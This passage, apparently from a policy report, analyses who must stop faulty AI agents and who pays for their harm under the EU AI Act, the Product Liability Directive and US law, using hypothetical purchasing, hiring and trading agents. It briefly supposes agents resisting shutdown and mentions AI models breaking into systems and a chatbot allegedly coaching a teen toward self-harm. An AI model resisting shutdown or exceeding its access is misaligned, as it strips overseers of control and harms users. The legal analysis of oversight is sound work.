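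The same records could show bias against rivals. The reviewer would compare how the developer treated customers with competing products, other customers, and its own agents after similar faults that caused similar harm. The reviewer would also look at timing. If safety suspensions of competitors often came in the week before the developer launched a similar product, or ended when a competitor changed owners without changing its software, the pattern would be hard to explain by chance.

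An experiment would be more convincing, because real cases are never exactly alike. Researchers who study discrimination in hiring send employers matched job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. With the developer's consent, an auditor could run a similar test using agents that buy from simulated suppliers. Forty accounts would run identical agents, all with a fault that makes them keep ordering blenders. The developer's records would show half the accounts as customers worth $10 million a year and half as customers worth $500, and a few in each group would appear to belong to a competitor. The staff on duty wouldn't know which accounts were tests, and the auditor would time how long each agent kept ordering before it was halted.

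## What the EU AI Act requires of developers and agent builders

A developer can refuse to take part in such a test, and its contracts leave most decisions about cutoffs to the developer. The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, limits that freedom somewhat. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and also covers American companies that sell in the EU. The Act contains several duties to stop an AI system or a model, but most of them don't apply yet, and most will never apply to a shopping agent such as one that orders blenders.

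### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The Act classifies AI systems mainly by use. *High-risk* systems, such as software that screens job applicants, carry the heaviest duties, including nearly all the duties to stop. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments in force since 27 July, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

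The rules for *general-purpose models*, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, have applied to developers since August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

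A high-risk system already on sale when the new duties would start to apply to it is exempt until its design changes significantly. For agents, that exemption may not last long, because software firms update them often. But it isn't clear whether replacing the underlying model would count as a significant change. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, notes that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, was still writing guidelines on the related idea of a "substantial modification". In the meantime, a firm might put off a useful update, even one that improved the stop button, to keep its exemption.

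### Three roles

Under the Act, the *provider of a general-purpose model* develops the model and places it on the market. The *provider of an AI system* supplies something people can use, such as an agent, under its own name. The *deployer* uses that system in its work.

The Act has no separate category for agents. According to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a help page from the Commission's AI Act Service Desk, an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and also counts as an AI system because it has some form of interface. The rules for general-purpose models and the rules for AI systems therefore both apply. The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary".

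Suppose the home-goods retailer bought its purchasing program from the software firm that serves three hundred retailers. The model developer is then the model's provider, the software firm is the agent's provider, and the retailer is the deployer. If the retailer wrote the program itself, it is both provider and deployer, because putting a system into service for one's own use also counts as providing it. Either way, the model developer isn't the agent's provider, even though the agent gets every decision from the developer's model.

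If the developer sells the agent itself, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT Agent, it is the provider of both the model and the agent. Under the 2026 amendments, the AI Office alone then supervises the developer's compliance, except for some systems, including certain ones from banks. The office can demand access to the agent, make the developer keep records, and have the agent withdrawn or recalled. It can also impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day the developer fails to comply. For a company with $40 billion in annual revenue, roughly OpenAI's, the maximum would be about $5.5 million a day. But a national authority that suspects a breach has to ask the AI Office to act, and may wait four months to hear whether it will.

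### Are buying and trading agents high-risk?

An agent that orders blenders or trades shares is usually not high-risk under the EU AI Act. The law firm Arthur Cox lists the high-risk areas in Annex III as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democracy, none of which covers those tasks. Some related tasks are high-risk, such as assessing a shopper's creditworthiness to decide whether they may pay in instalments, or evaluating the performance of warehouse staff.

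Builders should therefore think about their customers more than their technology. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) advises them to ask what deployers will use an agent for and which uses are reasonably foreseeable. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), classification similarly depends on the agent's *intended purpose*, as described by the provider in instructions, contracts and advertising. If those materials present the agent as suitable for almost anything and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat it as high-risk. Banning recruitment uses in the terms of service wouldn't prevent this if the company's advertisements show the agent reading CVs. Dividing the work among several agents wouldn't prevent it either, because the draft treats linked agents as one system if together they serve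 a high-risk purpose.

The guidelines won't bind the courts, and the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, which sells compliance software. If that version keeps the same approach, the high-risk rules still won't cover a program sold only for making purchases, but they may cover a general office agent that can also place orders, because of everything else it can do.

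A few duties apply even to the blender agent. Since August 2026, anyone who builds an agent that deals directly with people has had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI. A supplier's sales clerk who knows that software placed the sixth order for three hundred blenders may be quicker to query it. But the Act doesn't require the clerk, the retailer or the developer to stop the agent.

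Trading agents are subject to a stopping rule in financial law rather than the AI Act. Since 2018, EU rules on algorithmic trading have required investment firms to be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders immediately. It makes sense to place this duty on the firm because the firm has the connection to the exchange.

### Who has to stop a high-risk agent

Suppose in 2028 the retailer uses a new agent from the software firm to screen applicants for warehouse jobs, and the agent starts rejecting everyone over fifty. Screening job applicants is a high-risk use under the Act. The table shows who is responsible for each of the Act's main duties related to stopping an AI system, including those that concern the model.

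| Duty | Who owes it | What triggers it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build in a way to stop the system safely (Article 14(4)(e)) | Provider of the system | Supplying a high-risk system | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Correct, disable, withdraw or recall the system (Article 20) | Provider of the system | Reason to think the system breaks the Act's rules | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Suspend use (Article 26(5)) | Deployer | Reason to think that use as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | December 2027 or August 2028 |
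| Report a serious incident involving a system (Article 73) | Provider of the system | A link between a high-risk system and serious harm | In practice, the same dates |
| Report a serious incident involving a model (Article 55) | Developer of a model with systemic risk | A serious incident | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 |
| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model (Article 93) | Developer of the model | A request from the Commission | August 2026 |

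The software firm has to supply the agent with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. The retailer has to assign competent people to use it. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes the provider's job as design and the deployer's as organisation. The Act doesn't define a safe state. For a hiring agent, it might mean that no more rejections go out and the undecided applications wait for a person.

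*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that these oversight rules assume a kind of control that is hard to establish over agents in practice. A stop button is still useful, but much more so if the builder also makes the agent hold its rejection letters for a day before sending them. Otherwise the retailer's staff may not press the button until four hundred letters have gone out.

The software firm must also correct the fault immediately once it has reason to think the agent breaks the Act's rules. It may have to recall the agent, which under the Act can mean disabling a system that customers already have, so it might have to switch off the hiring agent for every shop that uses it. If the shops run the agent on their own servers, the firm's quickest option might be to ask the model developer to refuse the agent's requests, though Article 20 doesn't oblige the developer to agree.

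The retailer must suspend its use of the agent and inform the software firm and the national authority. Discrimination against older applicants would meet the test because it threatens a fundamental right. A financial loss, such as from ordering too many blenders, wouldn't trigger this duty even if purchasing were a high-risk use.

Perez objects that the retailer judges for itself whether it has reason to suspend, using instructions the provider wrote. The Act gives the retailer no independent way to discover a fault. A retailer that never compares rejected applicants by age may not know it has reason to suspend.

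The duty to report comes too late to prevent much harm. A provider has up to fifteen days to report a serious incident, ten if someone has died, and two for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. If a provider fails to deal with a non-compliant system, the national authority can order the system off the market, but the provider may first have up to fifteen working days to correct the problem. These periods are all much longer than the thirty minutes OpenAI's rule allows for pausing its own tests.

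Perez counts four parties with the power to halt a high-risk system: the person overseeing it, the deployer, the provider and the national authority. The authority cannot press the stop button itself. The Act sets out whom these parties must tell, but it does not require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped.

A provider that fails to build in the stop or to correct a fault risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same limits apply to a deployer that fails to suspend use. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A software firm with a turnover of €4 million would therefore pay at most €120,000, which may be less than it would lose by switching off its main product for a month.

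### When the duties change hands

A firm can also become the provider of a high-risk system that somebody else built. Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, this happens if the firm puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system. If the change is a new name, the two firms can agree by contract to divide the duties differently.

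Suppose the model developer sells a general office agent, and the retailer uses it to read job applications. If the developer had consistently ruled out hiring, the retailer has changed the agent's purpose and becomes its provider. The retailer must then supply the stop function, correct faults and draw up the technical documentation, which few home-goods retailers could do. But if the developer had advertised the agent for any office task, the Commission's draft guidelines would treat it as high-risk from the start. The developer would then be the provider and have these duties, including the stop function, and the retailer would only be the deployer.

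The original provider normally has to "closely cooperate" with the new provider. Under the 2026 amendments, this includes supplying technical documentation, warning of known limitations and failures, and giving access for testing, with fines for refusing. But a developer does not have to cooperate if it clearly specified that its agent must not become high-risk. Developers therefore have good reason to rule out high-risk uses in everything they publish.

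Perez argues that Article 25 can move the duty to act to the party less able to stop the system. The developer of the office agent, for example, runs both the model and the agent program, so it could stop the agent in a second. But the retailer has become legally responsible for stopping it, and may have no control beyond the buttons the developer chose to provide.

Perez acknowledges in a footnote that Article 25 moves duties only for the specific AI system, so the developer keeps its separate duties as provider of the general-purpose model. But those duties mostly concern documentation and, for the most capable models, large-scale risks. They don't require the developer to stop one retailer's faulty hiring agent.

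The wording of Article 25 offers a better answer, because it requires the original provider to give the new provider whatever technical access it can reasonably expect and needs to meet its obligations under the Act. Perez reads this as directed at *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. But the text mentions conformity assessment only "in particular", and the new provider's obligations also include a working stop. The retailer could therefore argue that the developer must give it a way to stop the agent. This argument fails if the developer ruled out high-risk uses, and even if it succeeds, it does not commit the developer to stopping the agent itself.

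Perez's concern also matters less for agents built by other firms. When the software firm builds its hiring agent on a model accessed through an API, the developer is never the agent's provider, so Article 25 removes none of the developer's duties. The software firm wrote the agent program and can include a stop that works without the developer's help.

In any case, Article 25 requires the supplier of a model used in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Perez points out that the Act doesn't specify what the companies owe each other when the system has to stop. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms for suppliers of tools and services. Similar terms for models could include an emergency contact at the developer and a deadline, perhaps fifteen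 minutes, for the developer to start refusing an agent's requests after the agent's provider asks. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which would be a good place to settle whether "technical access" includes a way to stop the system.

### What the model developer still owes

The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, which roughly means that their most advanced capabilities could cause harm across the EU. Developers of these models must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office. According to the AI Act Service Desk, a model's autonomy and use of tools, which agents rely on, can be decisive when the Commission designates models as having systemic risk.

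The Commission can go further and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The forty instruments that Perez surveyed contain no other binding rule on halting such a model. The word used in Article 93 is "request", but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, 3% would be about $1.2 billion.

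Such an order would apply to the EU market, so a developer would need to know where its customers are. That would be far easier than sorting them by nationality, which Anthropic couldn't do in June 2026, and American customers could probably keep the model. A restriction could be narrower than a withdrawal, but Article 93 doesn't mention suspending a single account or blocking a faulty pattern of use.

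Developers can also commit to stopping a model. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show that they meet the Act's rules, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Under Measure 4.2 of its safety chapter, a signatory that doesn't find a model's systemic risks acceptable must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model, as necessary. One of the risks it must consider is "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". If agents built on a model began to resist being switched off, a signatory might have to withdraw the model without waiting for the Commission to act.

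Perez notes a weakness in this arrangement, which is that the company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Commission must consider a company's promises under the code when it sets a fine, so those promises have some legal weight, but they still fall far short of an outside judgment about when to stop.

None of this fits a faulty model update that makes agents at hundreds of retailers repeat their orders. The losses might be large enough to affect the EU market, but the Act defines systemic risk as danger that comes from a model's most advanced capabilities, whereas misreading a supplier's automatic reply is a lack of capability. So the Commission would have trouble using Article 93, and the developer could reasonably conclude that Measure 4.2 didn't apply.

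The Act therefore makes the model developer the main halt layer only when the developer sells a high-risk agent itself or when the model as a whole poses a systemic risk. For other high-risk agents, the duties to stop fall mainly on the builder and the deployer. For ordinary buying agents, the Act lets a developer act as the halt layer but doesn't require it to. It also has no equivalent of the American proposal that developers must be able to suspend a faulty pattern of use. A retailer that wants the model developer to stop a runaway purchasing agent at any hour will have to secure that commitment by contract.

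## Does the power to halt make a developer liable for harm?

The developer may refuse to sign such a contract, because a company that promises to stop an agent is easier to sue when it doesn't. Even a developer that promises nothing has reason to worry about liability. Suppose a software firm sells a shopping agent, a customer runs it on a home computer, and it does some damage. The software firm designed the agent and the customer chose to run it, but the model developer could have stopped it by refusing its requests. If courts treat that ability as a reason to make the developer pay, they shift responsibility from the software firm and the customer to the model developer.

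The developer's power to halt an agent hardly matters if a customer argues that the model itself was faulty, but it is central if the customer argues that the developer knew about the harm and did nothing. EU product liability law covers faulty models and mostly leaves failures to act to national courts.

### The model as a defective product

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, replaces rules from 1985. It covers products that reach the EU market or enter service after 8 December 2026 (a May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December). An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless.

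Software now counts as a product under the European Union's Directive, even if customers only use it over the internet. According to the recitals that precede its articles, the developer of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. But the Directive doesn't cover services as such, which leaves some doubt about whether it covers models that run on the developer's servers.

The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) suggests asking who is really using the software, based on who chose it, decides when it runs, gives it its input, and checks the result. The Institute compares someone driving their own car with a passenger in a taxi. A shopper who sets an agent to find a toaster is more like the driver, so the agent is a product. A software firm that sends each step of the work to a model is probably the model's user in the same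 sense. The Institute is a private body, though, and the EU's Court of Justice will make the final decision.

The model is then a component of the agent. If a defect in the model makes the agent defective, the customer can claim the full loss from the software firm, the developer or both, and the companies can argue afterwards about who bears the cost. The developer is not liable if it proves that the fault lies in the agent's design or the software firm's instructions. MLex's *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* describes the same defence for a developer whose model a carmaker has built into a car.

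A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider how people will foreseeably use it and how it may change as it learns. They also consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm fails to sound. A firm that sells a kill switch as a safety product could therefore be more exposed to liability when the switch fails than a developer that is merely able to refuse requests.

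The Directive imposes nothing on a business or person who only runs an agent. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed strict liability for operators of AI systems, but the Commission chose to update the rules for manufacturers instead. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, supports that choice because digital products shift control from the user to the manufacturer. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car decides very little about how it drives. The argument is weaker for a shopping agent, whose user still decides what it may buy, how much it may spend and which accounts it may open.

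The Directive has thus already moved some responsibility towards developers, whether or not they can halt an agent. The developer of a defective model owes the victim just as much if the deployer watched the agent misbehave and did nothing. Only fault on the victim's side can reduce that amount.

### Does a cutoff count as control?

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. Under Article 11(2), it loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update, a missing safety update or a connected digital service within the *manufacturer's control*. Under Article 4(5), a manufacturer has control if it supplies or modifies part of the product, agrees to let someone else do so, or is able to supply software updates.

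The definition doesn't mention the power to cut off access. A developer can have that power without being able to update the model. For example, it might be unable to change a model it has installed on a customer's own computers, but able to stop it by letting a licence code expire.

The power to cut off access probably isn't control by itself under the Directive. A court might decide otherwise if it broadly applied what Wagner calls the principle behind the Directive, "liability follows control", and reasoned that anyone who can end the harm in a second controls the risk. But Wagner also finds that the Directive leaves out the general duties in product safety law to monitor products in use and to recall them, and it would be odd for the drafters to leave out recalls and then bring them back through the definition of control. Izquierdo Grau (2026), in *Manufacturer's liability for continuous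 product learning*, ties liability to the manufacturer's ability to modify the product and correct its defects, and cutting off access doesn't correct a defect.

This changes little for the largest developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can update their hosted models whenever they like, so they have control with or without a cutoff. MLex likewise treats a model that still receives updates as under its developer's control. A developer that removed its cutoff would therefore still have control unless it also stopped updating its model, which would make the product worse and probably more dangerous.

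Some cutoffs are also hard to distinguish from updates. Revoking an API key leaves the software unchanged, but a filter that blocked repeated orders would change how the product behaved, as did the new classifier Anthropic added when it restored Claude Fable 5. A claimant could therefore describe a missing filter as a missing safety update. According to one recital, the Directive doesn't oblige anyone to provide updates, but Wagner thinks it does in effect, because a manufacturer has to pay if the lack of an update causes damage.

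Keeping control of a model also weakens the developer's defence that nobody could have discovered the defect. The court looks at scientific knowledge throughout the period of control, not only on the day of sale. If researchers publish a fault in March and an agent deletes someone's files in June, a developer that sold the model in December and still updates it can't rely on what experts knew at the time of sale.

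### Getting the evidence

A customer can't see a developer's records, but a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence once the customer has made a plausible claim. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The developer may have to compile its records into a form the court can understand. In a case about an agent, the customer would probably ask what had changed in the model, which alerts it had set off, and when staff read them.

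If the developer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules, which could include some in the AI Act, or if it obviously malfunctioned, like a glass bottle that explodes in normal use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the customer only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works inside. The developer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

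These rules could turn a company's internal alerts into evidence against it. If staff investigated an alert about a commercial agent and let the agent keep running, as OpenAI's staff did before the Hugging Face break-in, the record could help prove a defect and would be even more useful for proving carelessness.

### An agent deletes family photographs

In January 2027, a woman in Budapest buys a shopping agent and lets it sort the receipts on her computer. The developer updates the model in March. The agent then mistakes a folder of family photographs for duplicate receipts and deletes it. A recovery firm charges her €600 to restore the files.

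The Directive covers the destruction of private data, including the cost of recovering it. She can claim from the software firm, and deleting photographs while sorting receipts is probably an obvious enough malfunction for the court to presume a defect. If the March update made the model defective, she can also claim from the developer, which can't defend itself by showing that the model worked in January. The developer's best argument is that the software firm shouldn't have let the agent delete files without asking. If that design caused the defect, the software firm alone has to pay.

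The power to halt is almost irrelevant here because the customer doesn't need to prove that the developer was careless. If other customers had reported missing files the day before, the developer would look careless for leaving the model running. But the developer of a defective model could owe her the €600 even if its staff knew nothing about the fault.

If she had a free backup, she would have no financial loss to claim. Wagner expects data claims to matter little in practice, because people can often restore their files, and files they can't restore usually have no market price. The Directive allows compensation for non-financial loss only where national law does, so she may be compensated for distress over lost wedding pictures in one country but not in another. She would also get nothing under the Directive for photographs she used partly for work.

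### An agent loses €40,000 in bad trades

A private investor lets an agent trade from a brokerage account, and over four hours it misreads share prices and loses €40,000. The investor cannot recover the loss under the Directive, no matter how defective the agent was or who could have stopped it.

This is a *pure economic loss*, meaning one that doesn't follow from an injury or from damage to property or data. The recitals exclude such losses, and the European Law Institute gives flawed investment software as an example. One common argument for the exclusion is that financial losses can spread to an almost unlimited number of people. Another is that a bad trade transfers money to the other party instead of destroying something, as a fire does.

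The exclusion can produce strange results. If the agent had deleted the only copy of the key to the investor's cryptocurrency, the investor could probably have claimed compensation, because the loss would have resulted from the destruction of private data.

| Loss | Does the Directive cover it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| €600 to recover private photographs | Yes | The agent destroyed private data |
| €600 to recover photographs also used for work | No | The exclusion covers any data with a professional use |
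| €40,000 in cryptocurrency after the agent deletes the key | Probably | The financial loss follows from the destruction of private data |
| €40,000 in bad trades | No | The loss is purely economic |
| $48,000 spent on 1,200 unwanted blenders | No | The retailer is a company and its loss is purely economic |

The investor can still sue under the contract with the software firm. EU consumer law may entitle the investor to a repaired agent or a partial refund of the subscription, but it leaves damages to national law. The bank or broker is unlikely to help. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses. The bank is also blocking outside agents from customers' accounts (Hong, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*, 2026).

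The investor has no contract with the model developer, so a claim would depend on national fault law. Germany's general negligence rule covers harm to people's bodies, property and similar rights, but not purely financial loss. A German investor would usually have to show that the developer broke a law meant to protect investors, or caused the loss deliberately and in a way that offends good morals. France's general rule on fault can cover purely financial loss.

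In a French court, the developer's power to halt the agent could therefore matter a great deal. Suppose the agent lost €10,000 an hour and the developer confirmed the fault at noon but left the agent running. The delay could account for at most €20,000 of the loss, or two hours of trading. The investor would have to show that a careful developer would have stopped the agent. The developer could reply that failover would have kept the agent trading on another company's model.

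The AI Liability Directive would have made such a claim easier to prove by giving people access to evidence and some presumptions in claims based on fault. The Commission proposed it in 2022, alongside the new product rules, and withdrew it in 2025. Wagner points out that it created no new right to compensation, so it wouldn't have helped a German investor whose loss the law didn't already cover.

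*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. In an interview with Jahangir (2026), *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility among the many firms behind an AI system. A new law would help with trading losses only if it covered pure economic loss, which reviving the old proposal would not do by itself.

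### Which countries are ready

The woman with the deleted photographs was lucky to live in Hungary, the first country to pass its national version of the Directive. All 27 member states must do so by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished with less than four months left. Twelve countries had drafts, with Germany, the Netherlands and Slovakia furthest along. Seven, including France and Ireland, had taken first steps, and five, including Spain, had made no publicly known progress.

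Austria will probably miss the deadline for putting the Directive into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government still hadn't sent a bill to parliament. A directive alone doesn't give a person a claim against a private company. After the deadline, Austrian courts will have to read existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can, but a consumer there could still have a weaker claim than a consumer in Hungary.

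Some differences will remain even after every country has finished. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to reject the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, while Germany will keep it for most products. A developer whose model fails in a new way might therefore be liable in Finland but not in Germany.

### What American courts might do

In the United States, product liability law varies by state, and judges made most of it. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarises the rules in *Restatements*, which courts often follow but don't have to. Under its Restatement (Third) on product liability, a component's supplier is liable if the component itself is defective and causes harm. The supplier is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product, and this made the product defective.

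*Garcia v. Character Technologies* applied these ideas to an AI company. Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Garcia sued the chatbot's maker and Google, alleging that Google had helped build its own technology into the product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the component claim against Google proceed. The judge decided only that Google could be liable if the allegations were true, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The component claim concerned Google's alleged part in making the product, so it gives little support to the idea that a company is liable because it could have cut off a service.

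*Raine v. OpenAI* comes closer. The parents of another boy who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT coached their son, and that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of messages about self-harm but never ended the conversations. If a court accepted that failing to end them was a design defect, people harmed by agents could argue that a developer should have built in an automatic stop.

Section 11 of the Restatement (Third) is more favorable to developers. It makes a seller liable for failing to recall a product only if the seller acts unreasonably after a government order specifically requires a recall or after the seller voluntarily undertakes one. Being able to recall a product doesn't by itself create a duty to do so. An order under the proposed AI Kill Switch Act might count as a required recall. Courts developed these rules for goods such as cars, which are expensive to find and collect.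 Courts might be less forgiving of a developer that can withdraw a model from its own servers. The European Law Institute notes that the Restatement (Third) hasn't gained widespread acceptance, so state courts may apply different rules.

A developer runs a greater risk of liability if it offers to watch over agents. Section 324A of the older Restatement (Second) of Torts covers a company that takes on a task it should recognise as necessary to protect other people. If the company does the task carelessly and physical harm results, it can be liable if its carelessness increased the danger, if it had taken over someone else's duty, or if the harm happened because others relied on it.

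Suppose a developer tells hospitals that it will pause any agent that orders an abnormal dose of medicine, and one hospital stops checking orders itself. The monitor then fails, and a patient receives ten times the right dose. The patient would have a good claim against the developer. A developer that had never offered to monitor the orders would be safer in court, which gives cautious lawyers a reason to advise against offering. Section 324A wouldn't help the retailer or the investor, because it covers only physical harm. American courts also generally leave purely financial losses to contract law.

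The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under federal law. People could sue developers over defective design or a failure to warn. Businesses that deploy AI would be liable in narrower circumstances, such as after substantially modifying a system or deliberately misusing it. The bill would therefore place most responsibility on developers, as the EU has done. It was still pending in the Senate in June 2026, according to the European Law Institute.

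### How liability would change the decision to stop

The economic case for making developers liable is that whoever decides how safe a product is should bear the full cost of its accidents. Wagner makes this argument for manufacturers in general. A developer that must pay for deleted photographs has more reason to test its updates, keep its cutoff working and have someone answer the phone at night. It can also buy insurance and spread the cost across its customers through slightly higher prices.

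One objection is that a developer would have to pay for the harm it failed to stop, but seldom for the harm it caused by stopping sound agents. In the earlier example of 10,000 purchasing agents, 50 of them faulty, suppose that the developer is liable for all the harm the faulty agents do and earns $1 an hour from every agent. Withdrawing the model from everyone would save the developer $100,000 an hour in claims and cost it $10,000 in fees. Using the filter, which stops 40 faulty agents and 199 sound ones, would save it $80,000 and cost it $239. The developer would be about $10,000 an hour better off withdrawing the model than using the filter, but the withdrawal would cost the owners of sound agents almost $300,000 an hour.

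Present law gives developers little reason to be too quick to halt agents that make purchases, since developers owe nothing for most financial losses. If anything, they have a reason to leave faulty agents running, because those agents keep bringing in fees. The pressure to halt too often is greater for agents that can injure people or destroy private data, though a mistaken halt is also easiest to justify for those agents.

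Another objection is that developers might avoid finding out about harm, because a company that doesn't monitor its agents has no embarrassing alerts to disclose. When Anthropic searched 481 million records for break-ins by its own models, it risked creating evidence against itself. Ignorance helps less under the Directive, where even the defence that the defect was undiscoverable depends on the most advanced knowledge available anywhere, not on what the company knew.

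Companies are more tempted to stay deliberately ignorant where liability depends on fault, although a court can also ask what a careful company would have noticed. They may also fear that withdrawing a model will look like an admission. The Directive lets courts consider a recall when deciding whether a product was defective, but according to its recitals, a recall alone shouldn't create a presumption of defectiveness.

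Under a better rule, a developer could be liable for failing to stop an agent only after receiving a specific warning. EU law already takes this approach to companies that host online content, which aren't liable for illegal material they don't know about but must act quickly once they do. If the retailer reported its account, the agent and the repeated orders, the developer would have to respond within a set time, using the narrowest measure that would work. The retailer would still be responsible for noticing the fault.

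Hosts sometimes remove lawful material to be safe, and developers might likewise stop agents that work properly after a false report from a competitor. The rule should therefore protect a developer that investigates a report and reasonably decides to leave the agent running. It should also count a warning from the developer's own monitoring as knowledge. Large developers should be required to do some monitoring, since otherwise they could avoid liability by not monitoring at all.

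### When the developer stops the wrong agent

A retailer whose agents were working properly when the developer cut off their model can usually claim little under its contract. Some contracts, like Anthropic's, exclude losses during a suspension, and business software contracts commonly cap damages at a year's fees. Under such a cap, a retailer that pays $5,000 a month could claim at most $60,000, however much it lost from empty shelves. Courts in many countries won't enforce a clause that excuses deliberate harm, so a developer that invented a safety reason for cutting off a rival would be in a weaker position. A developer obeying a valid government order would usually have a good defence.

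Consumers have stronger rights if a cutoff damages their property, because no contract can take away their claims under the Directive. Under its recitals, a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when it loses its internet connection, and a court could apply the same reasoning to an agent that loses its model. Suppose an agent buys electricity for a house and turns off the heating while prices are high. If the developer cuts off the model before the agent turns the heating back on, the pipes may freeze and burst. The homeowner could claim compensation from the firm that sold the agent, which could have prevented the damage with a simple timer.
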